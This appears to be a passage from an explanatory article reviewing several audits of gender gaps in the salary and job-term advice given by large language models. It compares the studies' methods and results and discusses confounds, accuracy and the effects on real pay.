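The models ranked 10 terms significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men. These differences depend on each other, because moving remote work up a woman's list pushes other terms down. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a family's breadwinner or its caregiver. The models generally ranked the terms people linked to caregivers higher for women, with a correlation of 0.71 in absolute value.

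The prompts did not mention children or a wish to work from home. An audit of base salary alone would also miss cases where a woman never asks for equity because the chatbot put it near the bottom of her list.

### Other audits found smaller gaps

In June 2024 Geiger and colleagues sent each of four versions of ChatGPT 98,800 prompts about a recent graduate negotiating for a program manager's job at Google. When the candidate asked for advice, ChatGPT suggested requesting $783 to $1,324 more, or about 1% of the salary, if the candidate gave the pronoun "he" rather than "she". When a hiring manager asked about the same candidate, no version had a statistically significant gap, and two of the four suggested slightly more for women on average.

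Sorokovikova and colleagues asked four models what salary applicants in Denver should request for junior and senior jobs in five fields. The user's message stated the applicant's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. They report substantially lower suggestions for women in some cases, and significant differences in 111 of 400 comparisons, or 27.8%. Only 40 of the 400 comparisons were between men and women, so the percentage is weak evidence about gender. The others were between ethnic groups or between expatriates, migrants and refugees.

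Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, had seven models act as hiring managers. The models read 120 real résumés from 24 fields, with different names or pronouns attached, and answered separate questions about whether to hire the person, how qualified the person was and what to pay. Women were 14.46% more likely to be hired and generally received higher ratings for their qualifications, but every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered them less pay than men. Across all fields, the pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar.

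The paper appeared in April 2026, but the models it tested date from 2023 and early 2024. Gerszberg and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers or to evaluate everyone fairly, and neither instruction reliably reduced bias. Their measure of bias comes from p-values, which depend on the number of queries as well as the size of the gap. An instruction that halved the gap in dollars could therefore appear to have almost no effect.

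| Audit | Who asks | Gender cue | Men's advantage in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born and colleagues, first study | Employee | Stated outright | $2,408 |
| Born and colleagues, second study | Names given for the candidate | Name and pronouns | $1,594 to $15,915 |
| Geiger and colleagues | Employee | Sentence giving pronouns | $783 to $1,324 |
| Geiger and colleagues | Employer | "He" or "she" in passing | −$551 to $331, none significant |
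| Gerszberg and colleagues | Employer | Name or pronouns | Under 3 cents on the dollar; none for two models |

### Why the results differ

The size of the gap depends on the model. In Born's second study, all four models received the same prompts, and the largest gap was ten times the smallest. Newer models aren't necessarily fairer. GPT-4 and an early Gemini showed no shortfall for women when acting as hiring managers, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested lower salaries to women when acting as advisers. But the tasks were different, so this doesn't show that the models got worse.

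The gap also depends on the prompt. In Geiger's audit, the same version of ChatGPT showed a gap when the employee asked but no significant gap when the employer did. The prompts differed in how they stated gender as well as in who was asking, since the employee declared pronouns in a separate sentence, while the manager used "he" or "she" in passing. Including that sentence could itself raise the suggested salary. One version suggested $3,936 more to employees who gave "they" as their pronoun than to those who left the sentence out, a larger difference than any between "he" and "she".

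Two of the audits tested the same version of GPT-3.5. As a hiring manager reading varied résumés, it suggested lower salaries for women. When a Google manager asked it about a graduate, its suggestions showed no significant gender gap. The model was the same and an employer was asking both times, so the difference must come from something else, such as the occupations, the wording or the statistics. Geiger and colleagues used a very strict significance threshold, which makes small gaps easier to miss.

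Occupation and experience could explain part of the difference between the Born and Geiger results. Born's candidates were mid-career managers and consultants, while Geiger's had just graduated. The same percentage gap is a larger dollar amount at a higher salary. Among the real candidates on Hired, the gap in requested pay was also close to zero early in a career and grew with experience. Models may have learned that pattern from their training text, but these audits don't show that they did.

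A model that treats women equally or better in hiring tests can still recommend lower salaries to them. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found no gender gap when GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash screened résumés. In a Japanese setting, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave higher scores to candidates with women's names. But all three models recommended lower salaries to women in Born's audit. A company that tested its model only on screening applicants could easily conclude that the model was safe to use for pay.

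The results differ again when models describe workers. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) had four models invent workers in 41 occupations. In official data, men in these occupations earned $7,592 more than women, but for three of the models the median gap within an occupation was zero. These were not the models in Born's study, so the comparison is only suggestive. We can infer little from equal pay among invented workers about how a model would advise a particular person.

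### What identical candidates leave out

Because the candidates are identical, an audit measures the direct effect of a gender cue and leaves out indirect effects through education and careers.

Geiger's results for degree subjects show how large those effects could be. On average, the four versions of ChatGPT suggested about $12,000 more for a computer science graduate than for a nursing graduate hired into the same grade of job at Google. Suppose 80% of men studied computer science and 20% studied nursing, with the percentages reversed for women. A chatbot that ignored gender would still suggest about $7,200 more for men on average (60 percentage points times $12,000). That is more than seven times the average gap between "he" and "she" when employees asked, but an audit that changed only the pronoun would show no gap.

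Whether the $7,200 is fair depends on whether degree subject is a legitimate factor here. The prompts also said that the project required expertise in the candidate's subject, so the $12,000 may partly reflect different work. Geiger and colleagues ask whether a degree should still affect the opening offer once an employer has decided that someone is qualified for a specific position. The same question arises about current pay when a user tells a chatbot what she earns. If the chatbot suggests 5% more than current pay to everyone, it repeats the rule that the Ninth Circuit rejected in *Rizo v. Yovino*. An audit that gave every candidate the same current salary would not detect this problem.

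Researchers could measure both effects with real career histories. They would compare the average advice for men and women with all gender cues in place, then swap only the cues. The difference that remained after the swap would come from the histories.

Even the direct effect isn't purely about gender, because a first name can also suggest age, class or ethnicity. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) found differences of up to 5% between groups defined by both race and gender. Born and colleagues used several names for each gender, which reduces the influence of any one name. But all the names were stereotypically White, which limits what the results show about other women.

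### Could lower advice be accurate?

Women earn less than men on average, and a salary prediction that is calibrated for both genders has to reproduce that gap. Chatbots that suggest lower salaries to women might therefore simply reflect the market. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's estimates closely match national pay benchmarks for occupations, but comparing them with a single benchmark for each occupation doesn't reveal whether they change with the user's name.

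Born's four models also produced very different gaps for the same candidates, so they can't all be accurate. Knowledge of the labour market is unlikely to explain why three of Geiger's four versions of ChatGPT suggested higher salaries for graduates of Hogwarts, the fictional school of wizardry, than for people who didn't name a university.

More importantly, an accurate prediction can be bad advice. At the invented firm that pays men $20 an hour and women $16, the accurate prediction for a woman is $16, but she has no reason to open negotiations at that amount. Companies on Hired usually bid exactly what the candidate asked for. If a woman asked for the lower amount because a chatbot predicted it, she would often be offered that amount, making the prediction come true.

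A better defence of suggesting a lower salary to women is that they often face discrimination when they negotiate aggressively, as Geiger and colleagues note, so asking for less could sometimes be safer. If that is the reason, the chatbot should explain the risk and let the user decide. The risk also varies, as women on Hired did not appear to receive fewer bids when they began asking for more.

Women may value flexibility more on average, which could be a defence for giving them different advice on the other terms of employment. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her own wishes is *statistical discrimination*, even if the average is right. They add that workplace norms and expected childcare shape those preferences, and cite research in which gender differences in demand for family-friendly terms shrank once people saw how much pay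 they would lose in the long term. They don't object to telling women about parental leave. A chatbot could give men the same information, or ask users what matters to them before ranking anything.

### From advice to pay

None of these audits measured what users later earned. The advice may not affect pay, since users may ignore it or check it against job advertisements, and employers may have a fixed pay scale. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) randomly assigned people to an AI coach, ChatGPT or a written handbook, but they worked through practice scenarios instead of negotiating their own pay.

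The effect on the pay gap also depends on what people would have asked for without the chatbot. On Hired, women originally asked for 2.9% less than men with similar résumés. If the same candidates had all followed advice with a 1% gap, as in Geiger's audit, their requests would have become more equal even though the advice favoured men. Advice with a gap as large as Claude Sonnet 4.6's would probably have made the requests less equal. To measure the actual effect, researchers would have to randomly assign job seekers different advice and record the salaries they accept.
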